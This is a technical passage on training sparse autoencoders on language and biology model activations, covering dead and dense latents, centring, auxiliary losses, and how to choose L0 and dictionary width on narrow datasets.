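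The size of the effect depends on how similar the activations are. If every activation has length one, then $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2 = 1$, and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is the average cosine similarity $c$ between two activations drawn independently from the dataset. It follows that

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{c}{1-c}}.$$

An average similarity of 0.5 gives a $\gamma$ of 1, while 0.9 gives 3 and 0.99 gives about 10. If 2,000 last-token activations from one template had an average similarity of 0.99, the formulas would predict that 37% of latents start out dead under ReLU, and 98% under TopK with the settings above. Activations taken at every token should be less alike, because they come from different words and positions.

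Published values of $\gamma$ for a model therefore can't replace computing it on the dataset that the SAE will train on. One pass through the activations is enough to normalise each one and compute the mean and standard deviation of every dimension. $\gamma$ is then the ratio of the lengths of the mean and standard deviation vectors.

### Slow recovery during training

A dead latent's weights receive no updates while it is silent, so it can revive only if something else in the SAE changes. Simon and colleagues followed this process in synthetic data with a $\gamma$ of 20.

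Latents that were dead only because TopK selected larger values mostly revived within about 200,000 training steps, as those larger values shrank. Latents whose pre-activations were negative on every input took much longer. The encoder in these SAEs subtracts a learned offset from its input, and these latents revived only as that offset approached the mean activation. When the researchers froze the offset, they never revived.

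The offset learns slowly because its updates don't grow with the size of the input, whereas updates to the encoder weights do. Live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean before the offset does, which removes most of the error that would have corrected the offset. At a $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the offset got within about 1% of the mean in 200,000 steps. At a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% of the distance after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

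Each step used a batch of 4,096 activations, so 200,000 steps correspond to about 4,100 passes through a dataset of 200,000 activations. Smaller batches give more steps per pass, but a short run on a small dataset may still end long before the offset has caught up.

Recovery also depends on the absolute length of the mean activation. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15, and their SAEs started with about 98% of latents dead. AlphaFold3's mean activation was 160 times longer than ESM3's, and after the same amount of training its SAE still had 98% dead latents, compared with 83% for ESM3.

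### Subtracting the mean

The direct repair is to set the offset to the mean $\mu$ before training, so that the encoder receives $x - \mu$. This makes the constant part of every pre-activation zero. Without any training, it reduced the share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3.

The repaired SAEs also had latents that detected more known biological concepts. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 concepts were detected well by at least one latent in an ESM3 SAE. A mean-centred SAE with 2,048 latents covered 100, while an ordinary one with 8,192 latents covered 73.

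Centring helped little on GPT-2 and Pythia because their $\gamma$ was already low at the layers used for training. The benefit could be larger on narrow prompts if $\gamma$ is higher there. Centring adds no computation during training, so there is little reason to leave it out.

The ordinary mean can be a poor centre because a few activations with unusually large norms can pull it away from the rest. On one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, subtracting the mean raised the initial share of dead latents from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced the share to zero. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median as the default and estimated it from only 500 tokens. Removing the special token at the start of each prompt may also help, since its activation often has an extremely large norm.

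Centring also puts whatever the prompts have in common into the offset from the start, so if a medical SAE has no "medical text" latent, that is not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Variance in only a few directions

Latents can also die when the mean is zero, if the activations vary along only a few directions. The pre-activations of latents aligned with those directions vary the most, so TopK selects those latents on nearly every input. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components carry 99% of the variance. Centring reduced the initial share of dead latents only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training.

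The effective rank measures how many directions the variance occupies. If $p_j$ is the share of the variance along principal component $j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

The effective rank equals 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, and it is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Simon and colleagues found that centring was not enough when the effective rank was below about 2% of the number of dimensions, or about 46 for activations of length 2,304.

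Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every principal component has the same variance, removed all the remaining initially dead latents in their tests. But it also changes the training objective, because an error in a direction that hardly varied now counts as much as one in the main directions. Whitening is risky on small datasets. A set of 2,000 activations has no variance in at least 305 of 2,304 dimensions, so full whitening would divide by zero, and many of the other small components may be mostly noise. Whitening only the leading components avoids dividing by zero and limits the noise.

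*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found a milder form of the problem in language models. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. These percentages aren't comparable with the 2% threshold because the paper calculated effective rank from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives higher values.

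The paper's repair, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the SAE's starting weights, not the activations or the loss. It computes the leading principal components of the activations (768 out of 4,096 in most of the experiments) and projects the random decoder directions onto the subspace those components span. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. The latents therefore start with directions along which the data vary.

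In SAEs with about a million latents on the attention outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1%. This required a second change, the SparseAdam optimiser. Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, and these go out of date while a latent is inactive. When the latent fires again, the outdated averages can cause an oversized update that makes it inactive once more. SparseAdam updates the averages only when the latent is active.

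Wang and colleagues expect their method to also help with the residual streams of some narrow datasets. In their one relevant comparison, the effective rank of Qwen3-8B's residual stream was 2,000 on computer code and 3,140 on a broad collection of Chinese text. This suggests that narrow data can lower the rank, although the two datasets also differ in language. In a very small dataset, the number of activations also limits the rank.

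### Auxiliary losses and resampling

Other repairs act during training. The most common is the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, known as AuxK. It takes the ordinary reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and has the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, often 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error. Training then minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2,$$

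usually with $\alpha = 1/32$. Dead latents thus receive updates that move them towards something the live latents miss. By combining this loss with an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder, Gao and colleagues reduced dead latents to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents.

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards poorly reconstructed activations. Ghost gradients, another method from Anthropic, train dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error.

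These methods work well if dead latents are close to firing. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 61–83% of latents were dead in ordinary SAEs trained on three layers of Qwen3-8B without the auxiliary loss, and almost none were dead in wider SAEs trained with it. But AuxK first applies ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative pre-activations get no update. On ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 25%, whereas centring kept the share near zero. Simon and colleagues suspect that ghost gradients also fail on such latents because the updates shrink exponentially as the pre-activation becomes more negative.

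Like residual fitting, these repairs may encourage memorisation on a small dataset, because they train latents on what the rest of the SAE fails to reconstruct. Resampling points a dead latent at one of the worst-reconstructed examples, and AuxK trains dead latents on the reconstruction error. None of these studies tested whether the repairs encourage memorisation, but a researcher can compare the revived latents with the rest by counting the distinct prompts on which each one fires.

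Training settings can also cause latents to die, whatever the starting geometry. One SAE began with no dead latents, but about 80% of its latents died during training under a very strong L1 penalty. A high learning rate can have a similar effect. Counting dead latents before training helps distinguish the two cases. If most latents are already dead, the researcher should check $\gamma$ and the effective rank. If they die later, the penalty, learning rate and optimiser are more likely causes.

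### Sparsity, width and the amount of data

Dead latents become more common as SAEs get sparser and wider. The table shows the share of dead latents in TopK SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on one layer of the Llama model.

| Activations | Latents | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 16,384 | 27% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream | 32,768 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
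| Residual stream | 65,536 | 61% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Attention output | 32,768 | 80% | 55% | 26% |

An auxiliary loss doesn't fully remove this effect. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic activations with known features, found more dead latents at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, had even more. Many of these latents still fired, but too rarely to register within the window. The paper attributes this to training having settled on a poor solution.

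Training on more data can reduce the share of dead latents. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained TopK SAEs on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model that computes a vector for each of 40,962 points on the globe. They used an auxiliary loss, counted a latent as dead after 5 million vectors without firing, and never reused data. They measured how much data each SAE needed for 90% of its latents to be alive. Wider SAEs needed more data, and the amount grew approximately as a power law with increasing sparsity. Some of the sparsest SAEs never reached 90%.

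Their reconstruction error levelled off only after at least 20 years of weather data, or about 1.2 billion vectors. Neighbouring points and successive times resemble each other, so the number of independent examples was much smaller. The result also doesn't show whether 1.2 billion distinct vectors are necessary. In Simon and colleagues' synthetic experiments, latents revived during thousands of passes over the same million examples, which suggests that some of the benefit of more data comes from the additional training steps. Repeating a small dataset may therefore reduce the number of dead latents without adding new concepts for them to represent.

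### Why few dead latents do not prove a good dictionary

A live latent only has to fire on something, which for a memorising latent can be a single training example.

In trained SAEs, too, a latent can be alive without being useful. *Size Doesn't Matter* compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose encoders use cosine similarity instead of the dot product. With an auxiliary loss, at least 99% of latents were alive in both, and their explained variance differed by no more than 0.4%. Yet the cosine version scored 14.6% higher on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict labels such as a text's topic.

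Reviving latents doesn't necessarily improve an SAE either. *Explanations that Transfer* reports that an auxiliary loss reduced dead latents from 2,713 to 38 in a medical-search SAE with 9,216 latents. Search quality stayed about the same on the training domain but fell in three of ten comparisons on other datasets. In the widest SAEs of Wang and colleagues, AuxK left fewer dead latents than Active Subspace Initialization alone but gave worse reconstructions, so the revived latents contributed little.

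*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a more favourable result on synthetic data with known features. Ordinary SAEs recovered substantially more features with resampling and similar changes, together with retuned sparsity and learning rates, though they still did worse than the paper's own method. Knowing the true features let the researchers check what the revived latents represented, which a count of dead latents can't show.

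A high count of dead latents also doesn't mean that the surviving latents are bad. Wang and colleagues rated 50 latents from an SAE with many dead latents and 50 from its repaired counterpart, without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no significant difference in how consistent the latents' meanings were. Simon and colleagues found clearer latents after centring the activations of ESM3 and a vision model, but in those cases the mean had also distorted the surviving latents. On a narrow dataset, many dead latents may simply mean that the SAE is wider than the data require. For example, Makelov and colleagues' hand-built dictionary needed only about 500 vectors for its task.

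An SAE can also have no dead latents because it isn't sparse enough. When Simon and colleagues trained mean-centred JumpReLU SAEs on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, none of the latents were dead, but more than 640 were active on each input instead of the intended 64.

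## Dense latents, and how to set sparsity and width

A latent that fires very often is harder to judge than one that never fires, because on narrow data the frequently firing latent may be the one the researcher hoped to find.

### Density depends on the dataset

Suppose a latent fires on 90% of activations from refusals and on 0.1% of all others. If refusals make up a share $s$ of the dataset, the latent's density is

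$$0.9\,s + 0.001\,(1-s).$$

The same latent has a firing rate of 90% on a dataset of refusals, 45% on a balanced set of refusals and ordinary replies, 1% on chat data where one reply in 100 is a refusal, and 0.1% on web text with no refusals. It exceeds the usual 10% cutoff for a dense latent once refusals make up about 11% of the data.

A researcher who discards every dense latent in an SAE trained on refusals may discard the refusal latent. It is safer to measure density separately on examples of the behaviour being studied, on similar examples without it, and on broad text.

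### How a shared concept disappears into the offset

The decoder offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ absorbs what every training example shares, but it can also partly absorb concepts that only some examples contain. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single-latent SAE on synthetic activations made from two independent features of length one. The latent learned the more common feature, and the offset picked up the direction of the other with a length of 0.2, equal to the fraction of activations on which that feature was active.

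A short calculation explains the number. If a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to a fraction $p$ of the activations, and the offset contains a length $c$ of that vector, the average squared error is

$$p\,(a-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2.$$

This is lowest at $c = pa$, where it equals $p(1-p)a^2$. That remaining error is the most that a latent for the concept can remove. The earlier formula for the value of a latent left out the offset, which hardly matters for rare concepts but matters a great deal for common ones:

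| Share of activations with the concept | Length absorbed by the offset | Error left for a latent to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.01a$ | $0.0099a^2$ |
| 50% | $0.5a$ | $0.25a^2$ |
| 90% | $0.9a$ | $0.09a^2$ |
| 99% | $0.99a$ | $0.0099a^2$ |
| 100% | $a$ | 0 |

If a dataset contains only refusals, the offset can represent refusal perfectly, and a refusal latent would add nothing. Adding non-refusals brings the latent back because it then has error to remove. That error is largest when the dataset is split evenly, but 10% non-refusals still leave nine times as much as 1%.

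The contrasting examples should resemble the refusals in everything except the behaviour. If the refusals all come from one template and the ordinary replies come from web pages, the SAE can use one latent for both the template and the refusal.

When the behaviour is present in most of the data, the sparsity rule favours a latent that fires when the behaviour is absent. Suppose 90% of the examples are refusals. The SAE can use a latent that fires on those 90% and adds the refusal direction, or it can put the whole direction into the offset and use a latent that fires on the other 10% and subtracts it. Both reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second latent fires a ninth as often. A researcher who finds no refusal latent should therefore also look for a latent that fires on ordinary replies and points the opposite way.

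### The dispute over dense latents

SAEs trained on broad text also have dense latents, and researchers disagree about what these latents are. Gao and colleagues describe one way they can be a sign of failure. An SAE that may use $k$ latents per activation can learn the $k$ directions that explain the most variance, much as principal component analysis does. This dense solution competes better with a sparse one as $k$ grows.

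To detect dense solutions, they averaged the density of the 768 densest latents in SAEs on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Dense solutions began to appear at around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$, where the latents were noticeably harder to interpret and adding more latents barely improved the reconstruction.

Gao and colleagues also found many of the same latents among the densest in SAEs they had trained in different ways on the same layer. One, active on about 40% of tokens, fired more and more towards the end of the context. Another, active on about 35%, did the reverse. A third responded strongly to the first token and weakly, with no clear pattern, to many others. A fourth, active on about 20%, responded most to repetitive text such as lists of dates. Several had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction, and the less dense latent in each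 pair always seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspect that these pairs are an optimisation failure, in which one latent cancels the other's spurious activity.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that dense latents mostly come from the model itself. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The results were similar with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 steps, so longer training didn't get rid of them.

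They also found opposite pairs, but explain them differently. Since a latent's value can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a direction along which activations can be either positive or negative. To identify these pairs, they multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions and took the highest product for each latent. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, because both similarities were close to −1. The pattern held for two types of SAE and for GPT-2 and Gemma.

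Sun and colleagues sort the dense latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs into six kinds:

| Kind | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Whatever idea is currently active in a particular text | Steering switches the topic as predicted in more than 75% of the cases where it switches |
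| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect the output least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Word class predicts firing with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
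| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

The mix of dense latents changes with depth. Latents for sentence and paragraph position appear mainly in the first ten layers and context-binding latents in the middle, while alphabet latents become dense only at the end. At layer 25, 20% of the dense latents are alphabet latents and 40% are nullspace latents. Some nullspace latents help regulate how confident the model's predictions are. Removing one of them changed the spread of the predictions far more than removing randomly chosen latents.

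The context-binding latents are especially easy to mislabel on narrow data. A judge model comparing steered text with examples from the same document could not decide which concept the text matched in 2–5% of cases, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other documents. One such latent was given labels as specific as a band's name when all the examples came from one document, but vague labels, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when they came from several. In a dataset about a single behaviour such as refusal, a latent like this could easily be labelled "refusal" although it tracks whatever the current text is about.

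The retraining experiment shows that something in the activations gives rise to dense latents, but not that each dense latent has a meaning. High-variance directions with no single meaning would produce the same result. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the model uses.

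The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles and conclusions suggest. Gao and colleagues found principal-component-like solutions when $k$ was at least a third of the number of dimensions, while the Gemma Scope SAEs are much sparser. At ordinary sparsity, Gao and colleagues found position latents too. The papers do disagree about the opposite pairs, and Sun and colleagues have the better evidence, because their explanation correctly predicts that both the encoder and decoder directions are opposite.

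### High-frequency latents and averaged scores

Smith and colleagues asked why JumpReLU training produces so many dense latents. The usual penalty is proportional to L0, which is the sum of the latents' densities. Two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens therefore incur the same penalty as one that fires on 19.9% and one that fires on 0.1%. If a dense latent improves the reconstruction, the penalty does little to prevent it. The same applies to TopK, which also constrains only the average density across latents.

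Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of each latent's density $f_i$. The penalty then has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right),$$

where $f_0$ sets the density at which the extra term becomes important. They tested it with 131,000 latents on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. It removed most of the dense latents and left the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK and gated SAEs.

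Whether the latents became easier to interpret depended on how the researchers averaged the scores. With every latent counted equally, there was no clear pattern. Smith and colleagues argue that this average is misleading, because a few uninterpretable latents can do most of the work while thousands of tidy ones rarely fire. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by density:

$$\frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i},$$

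where $s_i$ is the interpretability score of latent $i$.

For example, take an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50. Suppose 100 of the latents each fire on 30% of tokens and score 0.2, and the rest score 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.80. But the 100 dense latents account for 30 of the 50 latents active on a typical token, so the weighted average is only 0.44.

With weighted scores, most SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose. The SAEs with the new penalty became more interpretable again at high L0, which Smith and colleagues can't explain. Within every SAE, denser latents tended to have lower scores. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, likewise found that almost no latents in its high-frequency band had a clear interpretation.

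A density-weighted score also has a weakness. Gao and colleagues point out that a latent that fires on nearly everything is trivially easy to describe if the description only has to predict whether it fires. On narrow data, "fires on all these prompts" may accurately describe an uninformative latent. The scoring should therefore include contrasting examples and account for how strongly the latent fires.

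Smith and colleagues are unsure whether anyone should use the new penalty, because it may remove meaningful latents or break one uninterpretable dense latent into several uninterpretable sparser ones. On narrow data, the penalty could also fall hardest on the latent the researcher wants. With $f_0$ at 10%, for example, a refusal latent that fires on 45% of a balanced dataset would be penalized 5.5 times as heavily per firing as under the ordinary penalty.

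### Telling four kinds of dense latent apart

A dense latent in an SAE trained on narrow data may represent a constant offset, a direction resembling a principal component, a model-wide signal such as position, or the behaviour under study. Three measurements help distinguish these possibilities.

The first thing to check is a latent's density on examples of the behaviour, on contrasting examples and on broad text. If another latent points in the opposite direction, it is best to treat the pair as one line and measure each activation's projection onto it, since either latent alone shows only half of the variation.

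The second is overlap, measured as the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and the mean activation, and between the decoder direction and each of the top few principal components. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02, so even 0.2 is far above chance. Sun and colleagues' cutoff of 0.75 identifies latents that lie mostly along one component.

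Narrow data complicates both comparisons. In a dataset of refusals alone, the mean activation contains the refusal direction. In a balanced dataset, the first principal component may be the refusal direction, because the difference between refusals and ordinary replies may be the largest source of variance. To avoid rejecting the right latent, the researcher can subtract each group's own mean before computing the components. A latent for the behaviour should overlap much more with the difference between the group means than with these within-group components.

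The third measurement is ablation, which removes the information along the latent's direction and checks what changes in the model. If $d$ is the decoder direction, with length one, and $\bar{x}_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean activation of a reference set, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + \left(d\cdot\bar{x}_{\text{ref}} - d\cdot x\right) d.$$

For the narrow prompts, the reference set should be the contrasting examples. If the reference set were the refusals, the edit would replace a refusal's value with the average refusal's value, which would leave the behaviour in place. For broad text, the reference set should be broad text. Randomly chosen latents provide a baseline, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

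| What the latent represents | Density | Overlap | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant offset | High on both narrow groups, unpredictable on broad text | With the mean activation | Almost none on the narrow prompts |
| A principal-component-like direction | Similar in both narrow groups | With a leading within-group component | Small, scattered changes with no common theme |
| A model-wide signal | Similar in both narrow groups and on broad text | Possibly with the mean or a component, and with a simple property such as position | Changes on every kind of text |
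| The behaviour | High on the behaviour, low on contrasting examples and broad text | With the difference between the group means | Changes the behaviour much more than anything else |

The mean can also make latents dense before training starts, as the previous section explained. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose directions closely match the decoder offset.

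Position needs a separate check. If the dataset has one activation per prompt, taken from the last token, position is the length of the prompt. Harmful requests may be longer than harmless ones, and a latent that tracks length would then look like one that tracks harmfulness on the first measurement. Matching the two groups for length removes the problem.

If several dense latents remain unclear, the researcher can remove their subspace from the activations and retrain with the same settings, which takes little compute on a small dataset. If just as many dense latents appear in other directions, the settings are a more likely cause than any particular signal in the activations.

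### When L0 is wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a wrong L0 can change what the latents represent. Many researchers treat L0 only as a preference between a simpler description, at lower values, and a more accurate one, at higher values.

They began with synthetic activations made from five features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then initialized another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the first feature was instead negatively correlated with the other four, those latents gained a negative component of it.

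Mixing lowers the error because the SAE can't use enough latents to represent everything in the activation. If the latents that fire also include a little of the features that usually occur with their own, they make up for part of what is missing. In a larger experiment, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained SAE with one they built from the true features. With both at an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction would mean choosing the wrong dictionary.

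An L0 that was too high also produced mixed latents, but many others stayed correct. When L0 was too low, every latent was affected.

A real model has no list of true features to compare with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that needs no labels. A latent that represents one concept should be almost perpendicular to most activations, because most activations don't contain that concept. A latent that mixes many concepts will overlap with far more of them. To measure this:

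1. Take a batch of $b$ activations and subtract the decoder offset from each.
2. Compute the dot product of each one with each of the $M$ decoder directions.
3. Sort all $bM$ results from highest to lowest.
4. Read off the value in position $n \times b$, where $n$ is well above any plausible L0 and at most about half of $M$.

They call this value the $n$th decoder projection, and lower is better. In the synthetic data, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. A simpler measure, the mean absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, also worked.

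On Gemma-2-2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the measure rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100, which they conclude is too low. This is plausible because the probing results agree with the measure, but the evidence comes from only a few layers of two models.

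There may be no single correct L0. Some of the Gemma latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed, probably because the best firing threshold differs between latents. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, were less sensitive to a high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs.

None of these values carries over to a narrow dataset. The offset absorbs what the prompts share, leaving fewer features for the latents to represent. Makelov and colleagues needed only three vectors per activation in their supervised dictionary for the templated name task. With an L0 of 200 on such data, most active latents would have only noise to represent.

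### When the width is wrong

Too few latents cause mixing for much the same reason as too low an L0. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. In one experiment, they trained a one-latent SAE on two features, the second of which occurred only when the first did. The latent learned the first feature mixed with some of the second, and its similarity to the second was about a quarter of its similarity to the first. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixing didn't make the latent fire more often. A strong enough penalty did prevent mixing when the second feature could also occur alone, but not when the two features tended not to occur together.

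To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of concepts that the new ones now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should shift. In one case, a new latent came to represent stylesheet code in web pages, and the old latent that changed most represented the HTML attribute "rel", which is mainly used to link stylesheets. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tested.

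Having too many latents causes different problems. *Broken Latents* describes an SAE with eight latents trained on four independent features. The ideal result would have been four correct latents and four dead ones. Instead, two latents died, one was a duplicate, and one represented two of the features occurring together. Like a memorising latent, this combination latent lowers the L1 penalty. For two perpendicular features of length one, it needs a single value of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) instead of two values that add up to 2.

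Absorption is a related problem for concepts of which one is a special case of the other, such as "animal" and "dog". Whenever "dog" is active, so is "animal", and the SAE can save a latent by representing both with one. In the toy model, the result was:

| Latent | Fires when | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| General | "Animal" is active and "dog" is not | "Animal" |
| Specific | "Dog" is active | "Animal" and "dog" |

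The exceptions in the "starts with S" latent described earlier arise in this way. In an SAE trained on refusals, a general refusal latent could fail to fire on requests about weapons because a weapons latent includes the refusal direction. Removing the general latent would leave those refusals intact, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model refuses weapons requests by another mechanism.

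Absorption comes from the sparsity rule and gets worse with more latents, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse with fewer, so they call for opposite changes in width. Comparing a latent's encoder and decoder can help distinguish them. Hedging mixes another concept into both. Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder correct but gives its encoder a negative component of the specific concept, which keeps the latent from firing when that concept is present.

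Another warning sign is a latent whose non-zero values cluster around several levels. In *Broken Latents*, a latent that mixed features fired strongly when its main feature was active and weakly when only a secondary one was. These peaks were clear in toy data but probably overlap in real models. A single peak therefore doesn't prove that a latent tracks only one feature.

Changing the architecture can reduce one problem but leave or worsen another. Tied SAEs, which use the same directions for encoding and decoding, learned the four features perfectly with eight latents but still mixed related features when they had too few. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries hedge more. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several benchmarks by giving each inner dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one.

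### Does narrow data make splitting worse?

Training on very narrow data plausibly makes an SAE split concepts more. Few concepts vary in a narrow dataset, so an SAE of ordinary width has many spare latents, as in the experiment with eight latents and four features. The dataset's main concept also appears very often, and splitting a common concept into finer pieces can lower the loss more than splitting a rare one.

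The closest evidence is the over-splitting of name order in the templated task. That study didn't vary the narrowness of the data at fixed width and sparsity, so it can't show that narrowness caused the splitting. Splitting also happens on broad text. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Sun and colleagues found several latents for the same initial letter, for example some for any word starting with "b" and others only for words starting with "br".

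Splitting is not always an error. Makelov and colleagues point out that a two-valued attribute that seems natural to a person may not be part of the best sparse description of the model's activations. If the model treats weapons requests and medical requests differently, two refusal latents describe it more accurately than one.

A researcher could test the conjecture by training SAEs on mixtures with different shares of broad text, while keeping width, L0 and the number of distinct activations fixed. They would then count the latents in each SAE that fire mainly on one value of a known attribute. If the count rises as the share of broad text falls, narrowness is at least part of the cause. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to suspect excess width first, because width is easy to change.

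An SAE can also merge two concepts, which is the opposite of splitting. If the concepts always occur together in the dataset at the same relative strength, they add up to a single direction, and no choice of width or L0 will separate them. Separating them requires examples that contain one concept without the other.

### Sweeping L0 and width on a small dataset

Small SAEs train quickly, so a researcher can try many settings, but the number of independent examples limits the useful widths. The successful SAEs described earlier that were trained on one activation per text had about 16 to 20 texts per latent. At that ratio, an SAE trained on 2,000 last-token activations would have 100 to 125 latents, far fewer than the usual 16,384.

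However, hedging was worst at widths that small. It may be milder for a small, task-specific dataset, because those measurements were on broad text, which contains many more concepts. But if a dataset seems to need 1,000 latents and can support only 100, no setting will solve the problem, and the researcher needs more varied examples or one of the methods that start from broad data.

A sweep for 2,000 prompts might go as follows:

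1. Split the data by prompt, with separate sets for validation and testing, and include contrasting examples in each.
2. Start the decoder offset at the geometric median of the training activations.
3. Train TopK or BatchTopK SAEs, which set L0 directly, at widths of 32, 64, 128 and 256 and L0 values of 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, leaving out combinations where L0 is more than a quarter of the width. Use at least three random seeds for each and the same number of training steps.
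4. Discard settings where the error on validation prompts is much higher than on training prompts, or where many latents fire on only one prompt.
5. Among the rest, plot the $n$th decoder projection and the average similarity between decoder directions against L0 at each width. Leave out dead latents.
6. Choose an L0 just above the point where these measures start to rise steeply as L0 falls.
7. At that L0, choose the smallest width beyond which validation error hardly improves, then check the next width up for duplicates, combination latents and silent exceptions.

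The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because an SAE that memorises can score well on both measures in step 5. If its decoder directions point towards individual training examples, and those examples are nearly perpendicular after centring, the directions will be nearly perpendicular too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the measures only on synthetic data and on SAEs trained on at least 500 million tokens, where memorisation was not a concern.

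The curve may also have no clear minimum. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the measure was almost flat over a wide range of high L0 values, and only the steep rise at low L0 was informative. If a range of L0 values remains plausible, the higher end is safer, because in the synthetic experiments too low an L0 damaged every latent, while too high an L0 damaged only some. The exception is an L0 so high that the densest latents start to resemble principal components.

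If L0 changes during training, it should start high and come down. In synthetic data with a true L0 of 11, SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect latents.

Choosing the width is much easier when the dataset has a known attribute, such as whether each prompt is harmful or which template it uses. Most narrow datasets have at least one. For each setting, the researcher can count how many latents are needed to identify the attribute on validation prompts. For a two-valued attribute, one or two latents is ideal. If the count rises with width, the SAE is probably splitting the attribute. If no small group of latents identifies the attribute at any width, it may be missing from the dictionary or mixed into latents for other concepts. A linear probe can show whether the activations contain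 it at all.

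## Why good reconstruction scores can mislead

Researchers usually judge a trained SAE by its explained variance and loss recovered. Both scores measure how closely the SAE reconstructs the model's activations, and activations from a narrow task can be easy to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to the model's features.

### The baseline for explained variance

The same SAE gets a higher explained variance score if a researcher divides its reconstruction error by the average squared length of the activations instead of their variance around the mean. This compares the SAE with a baseline that always predicts zeros, rather than one that always predicts the mean activation.

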